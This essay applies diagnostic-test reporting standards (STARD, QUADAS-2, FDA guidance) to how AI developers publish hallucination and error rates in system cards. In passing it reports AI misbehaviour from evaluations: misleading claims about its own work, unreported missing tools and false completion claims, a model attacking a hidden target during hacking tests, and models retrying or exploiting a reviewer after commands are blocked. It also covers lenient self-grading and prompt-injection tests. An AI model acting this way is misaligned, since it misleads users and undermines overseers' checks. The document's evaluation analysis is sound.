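# How AI developers should report error rates: lessons from diagnostic test reporting

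## How medicine reports the accuracy of a diagnostic test

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish error rates for them in system cards and launch posts. A system card, also called a model card, is the technical document published with a model. A launch post is the public announcement, which usually includes a table of scores. Many of the error rates are for hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, though developers define the word differently. A hallucination rate of 5% means little unless readers know which questions the developer asked, how many there were, who marked the answers and how other models did on the same questions. Developers often leave out some of this information.

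Medical researchers have dealt with error rates for decades. Diagnostic tests, such as blood assays and scans, are sometimes wrong, and doctors need to know how often before they act on a result. Researchers measure this by running the test on a group of patients and checking each result against a better method. Many of the accuracy figures they published were too high, and many reports left out the information readers needed to notice this. In response, a group of researchers and journal editors published a list in 2003 of what such a report should contain.

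### The two-by-two table

The test under evaluation is the index test. The disease or condition it should detect is the target condition, and the reference standard is the best available method for deciding who has that condition, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, reserve the familiar phrase "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. If the index test can only come out positive or negative, every patient falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented test on 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition:

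| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 585 |
| Test negative | 10 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The columns give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The rows give the predictive values, which are the probabilities that a positive or negative result is correct. Of the 585 positive results, 90 are correct (15%), as are 9,405 of the 9,415 negative results (99.9%). Prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition, here 1%.

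So a test with respectable-looking figures is wrong about 85% of the people it flags. The test isn't faulty. People without the condition outnumber people with it by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a tiny one. Use the same test on 10,000 people at a clinic where 20% have the condition, and there are 1,800 true positives against 400 false ones, so that 1,800 of 2,200 positives (82%) are right. In general, with prevalence $p$:

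$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

A single overall error rate hides this almost completely. In 10,000 people, the test makes 505 errors (5.05%) at 1% prevalence and 600 (6%) at 20%, even though a positive result is probably wrong in the first population and probably right in the second. A "test" that declared everybody healthy would miss every case, yet its error rate in the first population would be only 1%, lower than the real test's.

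The arithmetic above also simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity constant while the population changes. Cohen and colleagues explain that both tend to vary with the setting, the kind of patient and the tests patients have already had. Figures measured in one hospital may therefore not hold in another.

### How study design inflates accuracy

In 1999 methodologists measured how much a study's design can exaggerate the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Across 184 studies containing 218 test evaluations, they compared studies that had a given shortcoming with studies of the same test that did not. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition divided by the odds among people without it. For the invented test above, the ratio is 9/1 divided by 1/19, or 171.

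The largest effect came from recruiting people already known to be ill and, separately, a control group. Such studies produced odds ratios three times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. (A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, here 95%.) For example, a test with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an odds ratio of 57. If the odds ratio were inflated to 171 and specificity still appeared to be 95%, sensitivity would appear to be 90%, so a test that misses a quarter of cases would seem to miss a tenth.

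Checking positive and negative results against different reference standards inflated the odds ratio 2.2-fold. Letting the people who applied the reference standard see the test result inflated it 1.3-fold, though the confidence interval extended down to 1.0, which would mean no effect. Incomplete reporting was also associated with higher odds ratios, by a factor of 1.7 when studies did not describe the criteria for the test and 1.4 when they did not describe the population. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of the methodologists' standards.

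Later analyses gave less clear results. A second team, working with 487 studies, found a factor of 4.9 for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had used such a design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. A further analysis of 705 studies found a statistically significant effect only for mixed reference standards. The effects of the other design features varied so much between tests that the researchers called them difficult to predict. A reader therefore cannot correct the result of a badly designed study by dividing it by a standard factor. The reader has to know what the researchers did, and often can't find out. The second team, for example, had also wanted to examine dropouts and uninterpretable results, but gave up because fewer than half of the studies reported them.

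### The STARD checklist

STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, first appeared in 2003 in two dozen journals. It produced only a modest gain, an average of 1.4 more items reported per study. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the revision now in use, presents a one-page list of 30 items as a minimum. A group of 85 people, including researchers, editors, journalists and funders, took part in the update. A companion document by Cohen and colleagues explains the reasoning behind each item.

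Under item 3 of the list, authors state the test's intended use, such as screening, diagnosis or monitoring, and its role beside existing tests. Readers need this information to judge whether a sensitivity or specificity of 90% is good. A cheap test used to decide who can skip an X-ray needs very high sensitivity, because a patient whose fracture is missed will go home untreated. High specificity is needed when a test is used to confirm a disease before treatment.

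Items 6 to 9 cover how patients got into the study: the entry criteria, how, where and when the researchers found candidates, and whether they enrolled everyone who qualified, a random sample or whoever was convenient. One study of sore throats in children enrolled patients when its first author happened to be in the emergency department. STARD allows this but requires researchers to disclose it, so readers can consider whether the children who came in during those hours resemble the rest. Excluding people on whom a test works badly also raises its apparent accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of studies of the exercise electrocardiogram that leave out patients on beta blockers. Items 20 and 21 cover participants' characteristics, including how severe their disease was, because advanced disease is often easier to detect than early disease.

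Many tests produce a number, and researchers must choose the threshold at which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, so each pair of sensitivity and specificity figures applies to only one threshold. Under item 12a, authors report the threshold, why they chose it, and whether they fixed it before seeing the data. One study of a stool test used 50 nanograms per millilitre because the Dutch screening programme expected to use that value. Researchers who try many thresholds after seeing the data and report the best one risk publishing a figure that later studies can't reproduce, especially if the sample is small.

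Authors give the reference standard as much space as the test. They describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it (item 10b), explain why they chose it over the alternatives (item 11) and state whether the people who applied it already knew the result of the index test (item 13b). Knowing that result is most likely to bias them when applying the standard takes judgement. For example, a pathologist who has heard that the scan looked malignant may lean towards malignant, which makes the scan appear more accurate than it is. The number and training of the people who read the results also matter, because readers of the same image disagree.

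Some results are neither positive nor negative. A biopsy needle may bring up no cells, or a lung scan may be inconclusive, and for some tests this happens up to 40% of the time. Suppose that 100 people have a disease and the test is positive in 80 of them, negative in 10 and indeterminate in 10. Sensitivity is 89% (80 of 90) if the indeterminate results are excluded, 80% if they are counted as negative, and 90% if they are counted as positive. Item 15 therefore covers how researchers handled indeterminate results, and Cohen and colleagues encourage them to report the number and the reasons too. Item 16 covers how they handled missing data.

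Item 19 is a flow diagram. It starts with everyone the researchers assessed for eligibility and gives the number lost at each step, with reasons, so readers can see the denominator of each percentage. In one study of a stool test for bowel disease, 229 of the 360 invited patients (64%) completed the study. Gaps often arise because the reference standard is unpleasant or risky. In up to 26% of diagnostic studies, some participants never receive it.

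Under item 23, authors report the two-by-two table as counts. In a study of whether pain over speed bumps indicates appendicitis, 33 of 34 patients with appendicitis had felt such pain, and 9 of 30 patients without it had not. Readers can calculate from these four numbers that sensitivity was 97% and specificity 30%. They can also see that more than half of the group had appendicitis, a far larger share than in the general population. Cohen and colleagues want counts as well as percentages partly because authors' mistakes in calculating sensitivity and specificity "are not rare".

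Item 24 covers precision, usually reported as 95% confidence intervals, and item 18 covers how the researchers chose their sample size. Many studies are small. A survey of eight leading journals in 2002 found a median of 118 participants, and sensitivity is calculated only from the participants who have the condition. One team planning a study of bowel scans had to recruit about 600 people to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, because it expected only 12% of them, about 72, to have the growths it was studying.

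Item 14 covers comparisons between tests. Studies usually give both tests to the same patients, and the analysis should use that pairing. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a study that compared two kinds of mammography with a suitable paired statistical test and reported a p value. They note that a p value does not show how much better one method is, and that the study could have reported the difference in sensitivity with a confidence interval. Item 4, the hypothesis, also matters here, because a team that names its main comparison in advance has less room to pick a favourable one later. In a survey of 126 reports from 2010, 88% stated no clear hypothesis.

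### STARD-AI

Software that reads X-rays or retinal photographs is a diagnostic test, but STARD 2015 has no items on training data or software versions. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues extended it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025. They began by reviewing the literature, surveying experts and consulting patients and the public. More than 240 people then took part in a modified Delphi process, voting on proposed items over several rounds, before a consensus meeting.

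*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Sounderajah and colleagues count 18 as new or modified, and *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for a study of software that detects AI-written text, splits these into 14 new and four modified. The additions cover matters that hardly arise with a blood test. Researchers disclose where the data came from, who labelled them and with what expertise, which software version they tested, and how the developers trained and validated it. They also report any analysis of the system's errors and of its fairness across groups, any commercial interests, and whether the outputs have been stored for others to audit. Item 28 may be the most useful for developers of general models. It covers whether the target condition is as common in the test data as among the people the test is intended for.

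An outside evaluator can fill in much of the STARD-AI checklist, but not the item on how the index test was developed. For that item, *AUDIT-AI* could state only that the detectors' vendors do not disclose this and that the versions had been recorded. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists length as a possible barrier to use, along with the risk that the technology changes faster than the checklist items. STARD-AI is also a guideline for diagnostic tests. Studies of language models in healthcare have their own guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*.

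### Reporting, judging and regulating

A study can comply with every item of STARD and still be bad. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the item on blinding is meant to let readers know who saw which information, whether or not blinding is desirable. To judge the study itself, reviewers use a separate tool called QUADAS-2 (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

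Reviewers using the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear in four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. For the first three, they also rate applicability, which is how well the study matches their own question. An unbiased study in children, for example, may reveal little about a test's accuracy in adults. An author who reports choosing the threshold after looking at the data has met STARD's standard for reporting thresholds, but a QUADAS-2 reviewer must then answer "no" to the question of whether the threshold was prespecified, which flags possible bias.

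The two jobs depend on each other, because a reviewer can't rate what a paper leaves out. Reitsma and colleagues reserve the rating "unclear" for this case, in which a careful study with a poor write-up looks the same as a careless one. They also warn against reading too much into a confidence interval, which describes random error, not bias. A thousand badly chosen patients yield a narrow interval around the wrong number. A successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. With it, according to the University of Bristol, reviewers rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. That would suit system cards, because one card can contain many measurements of very different quality.

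A company that wants to sell a new diagnostic test in the United States may have to submit its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes how the agency would like those results reported. The guidance is not binding, and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law, but the FDA, unlike a journal editor, decides whether the test reaches the market.

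Much of the FDA's guidance overlaps with STARD. The FDA recommends reporting the two-by-two table, 95% confidence intervals, and fractions next to percentages (490/500 as well as 98.0%). It also recommends that companies report how many subjects they planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted, and that they test the final version of the device under its final instructions for use. Results from people outside the intended use population should be reported separately. Correct negative results in healthy volunteers, for example, do not count towards specificity if doctors would never give the test to healthy people.

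The guidance goes further than STARD in naming practices to avoid, and two of them bear directly on AI. The first is using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" when a company has compared its test with another imperfect test rather than a reference standard. The FDA wants these results called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The calculation is the same, but the terms differ because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

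The second practice is discrepant resolution. A company runs its new test and an imperfect comparison test on everyone, then uses a third method to recheck only the cases where the two disagree. Where the third method matches the new test, the company changes the comparison result. These changes can only increase agreement between the two tests, because nobody rechecks the cases where they agreed, even though both tests may be wrong in some of them. An AI developer does the same thing by re-examining only the answers marked wrong and correcting the answer key wherever the model turns out to have been right.

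### Carrying the terms over to AI

Most of this vocabulary has an AI counterpart, and the two-by-two table applies unchanged when a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message is spam. Open-ended answers fit less well. If a model writes four paragraphs containing twenty claims, two of them false, someone has to decide before counting whether that is one error, two errors or a 10% error rate. Intended use is also harder to define. A study of a test for knee fractures is designed around an obvious population, people with injured knees, but people use the same language model to summarise contracts, fix software and ask about a rash.

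| Medical term | AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | A model in one stated configuration, including its effort setting (how much computation it may spend on reasoning before it answers) | Close |
| Reference standard | The best available method for deciding what the right answer is; a grader (a person or model) marks answers against it | Loose: many questions have several acceptable answers, and a model grader may measure agreement more than correctness |
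| Intended use population | Production traffic, the requests that real users send | Loose: no single intended use |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The same measures, for yes-or-no tasks | Loose for open-ended answers, which are neither positive nor negative |
| Prevalence | The share of requests of a given kind, such as those that rest on a false premise | Loose: it differs from one user group to the next |
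| Predictive value | The probability that an answer the model gives is right | Fairly close: it too depends on the mix of questions |
| Threshold | The cut-off at which a model answers instead of abstaining | Loose: often a product of training, with no number attached |
| Indeterminate result | Abstention, a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know | Loose: abstaining is sometimes the right response |
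| Comparator | Another model, person or tool whose error rate the developer measures alongside | Close |
| Participant flow | Counts of prompts selected, run, graded and dropped | Close |

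## What AI developers publish about errors today

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card as a short document that would include results by subgroup, the decision threshold behind each figure and a measure of variation, such as a confidence interval. The STARD list also includes thresholds and confidence intervals, so AI researchers had proposed part of the medical convention years before ChatGPT was released.

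Cards have since grown very long, but their passages on hallucination are short. The table below covers eight measurements from four documents. OpenAI published three of them: the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); the launch post that accompanied it in September, *GPT-6 Astra*; and an earlier launch post, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026). The fourth is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it also offers to the general public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies released successors in November 2026.

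"Not stated" means the developer does not give the information in the text of the passage. Any chart of the results may contain more information.

| Passage | What counts as an error | Items | Population | Grader | Effort setting | Interval | Comparator | Absolute rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra card: flagged conversations | Any factual error in a response; repeating the error a user flagged | Not stated | ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for errors | Not stated | Several | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol | Chart only |
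| OpenAI, Astra post: internal hallucination benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Maximum at any effort" | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol (12.2%) | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, Astra card: coding deception | Misleading statement in the final response | Not stated | Coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty | Not stated | Maximum | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol (4 times as high) | Chart only |
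| OpenAI, Astra card: broken search tool | Failing to mention that search was unavailable | Not stated | Tasks that normally need a search | Not stated | Maximum | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol (10 times as high) | Chart only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant post: high-stakes prompts | "Hallucinated claims", not defined | Not stated | Prompts on medicine, law, finance and similar areas | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not stated (52.5% fewer) |
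| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant post: flagged conversations | "Inaccurate claims", not defined | Not stated | Difficult conversations that users flagged for errors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not stated (37.3% fewer) |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 card: AA-Omniscience | Incorrect answer; abstentions counted separately | Not stated | Public questions on 41 topics, no web access | Not stated | Not stated | Error bars | Earlier Claude models | Chart only (net score 0.57) |
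| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 card: MASK | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | 904 | Public test questions | Not stated | Not stated | 95% | Earlier Claude models | Chart only |

No developer names the grader in any of the eight passages, and only one passage gives the number of items. OpenAI's 4.2% is the only error rate stated in the text, and it is also the only measurement that lacks both a definition and a population.

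### From rates to reductions

OpenAI published more than this a year ago, when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to a summary of the results by Aigazine, an online outlet, OpenAI tested its models on thousands of prompts that mirrored real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI model with web access grade the responses. About 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

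These numbers are useful in a way that none of OpenAI's later ones are, because they come from prompts that resemble ordinary use. A ChatGPT user can read 5.8% as a rough estimate of how often a response will contain a serious mistake. The rate for the same model differs sevenfold depending on whether the developer counts claims or responses. OpenAI also tested three generations in the same way, so readers can see that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 and that part of GPT-5.2's improvement reversed that decline. Aigazine reported that hallucinations fell by "roughly 30 to 40 percent", but the same figures give reductions from 21% to 47%, depending on whether one counts claims or responses and which earlier model is the baseline.

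Five months later OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant. Its launch post reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects. On "especially challenging conversations" that users had flagged for factual errors, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. OpenAI named the older model and the kinds of prompt, details that some developers leave out of their marketing. It did not say in the text how often either model was wrong. A fall of 52.5% could take the rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and the difference matters to a patient asking about a drug interaction. The decimal places also suggest a precision that readers can't check without the number of prompts.

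By GPT-5.6, OpenAI seems to have dropped the rate on production-like prompts from its system cards as well. In the contents list of OpenAI's card for that model, the hallucination section has only one subsection, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The Astra card has the same single subsection, as do the 7 October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), and the 26 October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The change therefore happened between December 2025 and the GPT-5.6 release.

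Developers have a reasonable case for using hard test sets. When a model errs in fewer than one claim in a hundred, most of the prompts in a realistic sample don't help show whether the next model is better, and a set of prompts known to cause errors shows this more efficiently. OpenAI gives a similar reason for rebuilding its safety tests around difficult cases after models came close to perfect scores on the older ones. But OpenAI could have added a hard set for this reason and still kept the realistic one.

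OpenAI can still test on realistic traffic. For the Astra card, it simulated how the model would have behaved on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool, and looked for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. The GPT-5.6 card describes a similar simulation with ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI could count factual errors in such a simulation and again report a measure close to the one it gave for GPT-5.2. This would be harder than it sounds because someone has to check the facts, but OpenAI managed it in 2025.

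### The hallucination section of the Astra card

The Astra card has five sentences and one chart on hallucination. OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It then measured how often a model made any factual error, and how often it repeated the flagged one. Both definitions are usable. Repeated errors should also be fairly easy to identify, since the grader knows what to look for.

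OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is "significantly less likely" to repeat the flagged ones. The gains are largest when the models do very little reasoning. Everything else is in the chart. "Significantly" may refer to a statistical test, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in the passage.

OpenAI says that it chose the conversations to capture cases especially prone to hallucination. It expects error rates on them to be "much higher than the true error rates in production" and warns readers not to treat them as production rates. STARD's items on recruitment are meant to produce this kind of disclosure, which many medical authors have failed to make. Because the conversations were selected this way, the card contains no estimate of how often Astra gets facts wrong for its users, beyond OpenAI's statement that the rate is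 much lower than the chart shows.

The selection may also bias the comparison. If a hospital collects the cases that one doctor misdiagnosed and shows them to a second doctor, the second will probably do better even if both are equally good, because the cases were chosen for the first doctor's mistakes. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It calls the lower scores of older models "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat them. It doesn't include this caveat in its comparison of hallucination rates. The size of any bias depends on how many of the flagged errors were Sol's own, and OpenAI refers only to "prior models".

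Two other tests in the card concern false statements a model makes about its own work. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks and counted misleading claims in the final message, such as reporting a check the model never ran. In the other, it gave them a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model didn't say that it couldn't search. Both behaviours can mislead a user as badly as a wrong date or an invented citation. At the highest effort setting, Sol's rate was four times Astra's in the coding test and ten times Astra's in the search test. The text contains only these multiples, not the rates, so tenfold could mean 50% against 5%, which would be alarming for both models, or 1% against 0.1%.

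OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it gives models in its own products to discourage such behaviour, and it selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty. It discloses this and warns against expecting the coding rates to match those in production. But the warning does not cover the multiples, so a reader could easily assume that Astra is also four times as honest in everyday coding, which the test does not establish.

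The same kind of dishonesty appeared in the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI put this in the safety overview at the front of the card, where readers will see it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because companies have little commercial reason to publicise a regression.

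### What the 4.2% measures

OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes a table with a row labeled "Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better)", which lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table has dashes for Anthropic's and Google's models. The 4.2% figure may not measure how often Astra gets facts wrong, though most people would assume it does from press coverage that treated it as the model's hallucination rate.

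The row is in a table headed "Alignment", among tests of whether a model stays within its permissions. In the text on alignment, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, and writes that in one evaluation Astra was "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The row's numbers fit that description, since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9. They fit the flagged conversations less well. OpenAI chose those conversations for being prone to hallucination, yet 4.2% would be lower than the 5.8% of responses in which GPT-5.2 Thinking made a major error on ordinary prompts. This is weak evidence, because Astra is a much better model than GPT-5.2 and the 4.2% might be a share of claims rather than responses.

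However, OpenAI never links the row to the capability test, and "hallucination" without a qualifier usually refers to factual errors. The row could also come from a third test that OpenAI has not described. It more likely reports the capability test, but the published documents don't confirm this.

Outside researchers had the same trouble. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University looked for the benchmark in the system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation". They pointed out that OpenAI had left out even the number of test items. The omission is serious for a rate as small as 4.2%, which OpenAI also changed to 2% and back around the launch. A company spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", which is a lot for a rate this small.

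Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax deadline cares about factual errors, while someone who hands it a week of office work also needs to know whether it will claim to have sent an email that it had no means of sending. If the benchmark covers only claims about what the model has done, OpenAI's launch post contains no figure for how often Astra gets facts wrong.

### One test, two numbers

Below the tables in the launch post, OpenAI notes that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". For a mathematics test, this means that OpenAI ran the model at several effort settings and published the best score. For an error rate, the maximum would literally be the worst result. OpenAI presumably means the best result here too, but then readers don't know which setting produced it or whether anyone uses that setting.

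One of the alignment tests suggests how much this can matter. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and hid a second, easier target in the software that ran the test. A well-behaved model should leave the second target alone, even if it keeps failing at the first. Sol went after the second target 48.2% of the time according to the launch post, and 55.4% of the time, at maximum reasoning effort, according to the system card. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The launch post may show Sol's best result at any setting, and Sol may have misbehaved more when it reasoned longer. The difference could also come from a separate run or another way of counting. Astra's rate was zero in both documents.

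In another case, different definitions of failure appear to explain the gap between the card and the launch post. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. OpenAI tested what a model does after a command is blocked. The model may give up or look for a safer method, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the review system. In the card, Sol fails in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and exploits a weakness in 0.3%. In the launch post, the row called "Internal circumvention benchmark" gives Sol 0.29%, which is about one-seventeenth of the card's failure rate but matches its rate for exploiting a weakness.

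In both cases the launch post makes the older model look better than the card does, so neither discrepancy flatters Astra. The discrepancies look more like the result of different teams summarising the same work than an attempt to exaggerate progress. They are still a problem for readers, because the launch post gives the number without a definition, and far more people read the launch post than the card.

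### Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic starts its section on honesty by stating that it ran every test there on the final snapshot of the model, a detail medical reviewers would appreciate. For factual errors it used AA-Omniscience, an existing public benchmark on which a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain. The headline result is a net score of 0.57, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. The score alone doesn't determine the error rate. A model would score 0.57 if it answered 57% of the questions correctly and abstained on the rest, or if it never abstained and got 21.5% wrong.

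Anthropic publishes a second chart that shows correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. It also explains that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The net scores of the two models are within each other's error bars. A developer that reported only accuracy could have presented the same results as an improvement. The main omissions are the number of questions and the grader, and the error rate appears only in the chart.

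The best-documented measurement in the section comes from MASK, a test for something close to lying. It measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from a user or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Anthropic gives a 95% confidence interval and the number of prompts, 904, which is enough to calculate that the margin of error is at most about 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models because, when a system prompt steered it towards a conspiracy theory such as a faked moon landing, it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it anyway, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm".

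For its largest test, an automated audit, Anthropic wrote or generated about 2,100 scenarios. Two AI models each used them to probe the model under test, for about 4,100 investigations in total. Anthropic scored two forms of hallucination, among other things. "Input hallucination" means inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. A "false completion claim" is a claim that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Anthropic defines these terms more carefully than OpenAI defines its benchmark, and it includes 95% intervals. It found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models.

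The audit gives scores out of 10, and Anthropic describes a lower score as "a lower rate or severity", so an average of 1.5 could come from a few serious fabrications or many trivial ones. The scores are good for ranking models, but a user can't work out from them how often to expect a false completion claim. Anthropic lists several limits of the audit, including thin coverage of impossible tasks, and discloses that it cut off the vertical axis in many charts. Readers who miss that note may mistake small differences between models for large ones.

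The card also reports a bias that affects how far readers can trust figures of this kind. Anthropic tested whether Claude grades transcripts more leniently when told that another Claude wrote them, and Mythos 5.1 did, by about 0.1 points out of 10. The bias is small, but it favours the developer whenever a company uses its own model as the grader, and few readers could have guessed its size.

The other result is that behaviour was slightly worse on several measures when Anthropic repeated part of the audit, about 720 investigations, with Fable 5.1's safety filters and model substitutions switched on. When the filters catch a request on a sensitive subject, an older Claude model may answer instead. This is like testing a diagnostic kit as sold as well as its reagent in the laboratory. In the section on honesty, Anthropic doesn't report repeating the tests of factual accuracy this way.

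### What OpenAI reports well

The Astra card also contains measurements that would pass much of a STARD review, so OpenAI knows how to report them. Its table of jailbreak results includes 95% confidence intervals. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which guards against a model scoring well only because it has learned the test. For its image tests, OpenAI notes that one apparent decline is not statistically significant.

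Gray Swan, an outside company, ran the test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The card gives enough detail for a reader to begin disputing the result. It lists the number of attacks (1,810), the competitions they came from, the kinds of task and the number of attempts per scenario (15). It also gives the attacks' absolute success rates, which were 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

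OpenAI's reporting on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, is good enough that readers can check the arithmetic. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It publishes the raw score, the average length and the adjusted score. Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its average answer had 3,185 characters:

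$$68.2 - 1.47 \times \frac{3185 - 2000}{500} = 64.7$$

This is the adjusted score in the card. Readers who think the penalty is too harsh can apply their own. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures in September because of a misconfigured test and recorded the correction in a dated change log.

OpenAI also published absolute rates for a test of harmful mistakes in office software, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Without extra instructions, the overall rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Users get this policy by default, so Astra's advantage for them is less than threefold, compared with more than fivefold without the policy. Readers can see this difference only because OpenAI published all four rates. A single multiple, which is how it reported coding deception and the broken search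 tool, would have hidden it. The table has no counts or intervals, so readers can't tell whether Astra's 0.0% for destructive actions comes from fifty runs or five thousand.

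## What counts as an error, and who decides

To calculate an error rate, a developer has to decide what counts as one error and what to divide the number of errors by. Someone then has to mark the answers. In a study of a diagnostic test, these decisions are usually simple because each patient gets one result. But if a patient has ten tumours and a scan shows nine, the scan's sensitivity is 90% counted by tumour and 100% counted by patient. A language model's output has no obvious unit to count, so developers have more choices, and their choice can make the error rate many times higher or lower.

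### Claims, responses and runs

Readers easily confuse error rates per claim with error rates per response, even though the two differ sevenfold for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Mashable's article on the GPT-5 system card, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), reported that the model made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time and concluded that "roughly one in 10 responses" could contain hallucinations. If all responses make the same number of claims, one in ten is the lowest possible figure, and it would require every response with a wrong claim to contain only wrong claims. If each response made ten claims and errors were independent, 64% of responses would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share was probably lower, but nobody can calculate it from the rate per claim.

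The gap grows when a model works as an agent and carries out a task in many steps. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, that one mistake ruins the task, and that mistakes are independent. The chance that a 50-step run fails is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$$

To keep failed runs below 1%, the agent could make a mistake at only about one step in 5,000. Real agents fail in a smaller share of runs than the formula predicts, because they sometimes notice and repair a mistake, and because some tasks are so hard that many of the mistakes fall in the same few runs. The size of the difference is hard to guess, so a developer should count failed runs directly.

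Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes both kinds of rate for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. A grader marks each answer against an average of about 13 criteria. Artificial Analysis describes its headline figure as the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and its secondary figure as the average share of criteria met. A model that met 95% of the criteria overall would meet all of them in only about half of its attempts if its failures were scattered at random, but in 95% of its attempts if the failures all fell in the same few answers. Readers need both figures to distinguish these cases.

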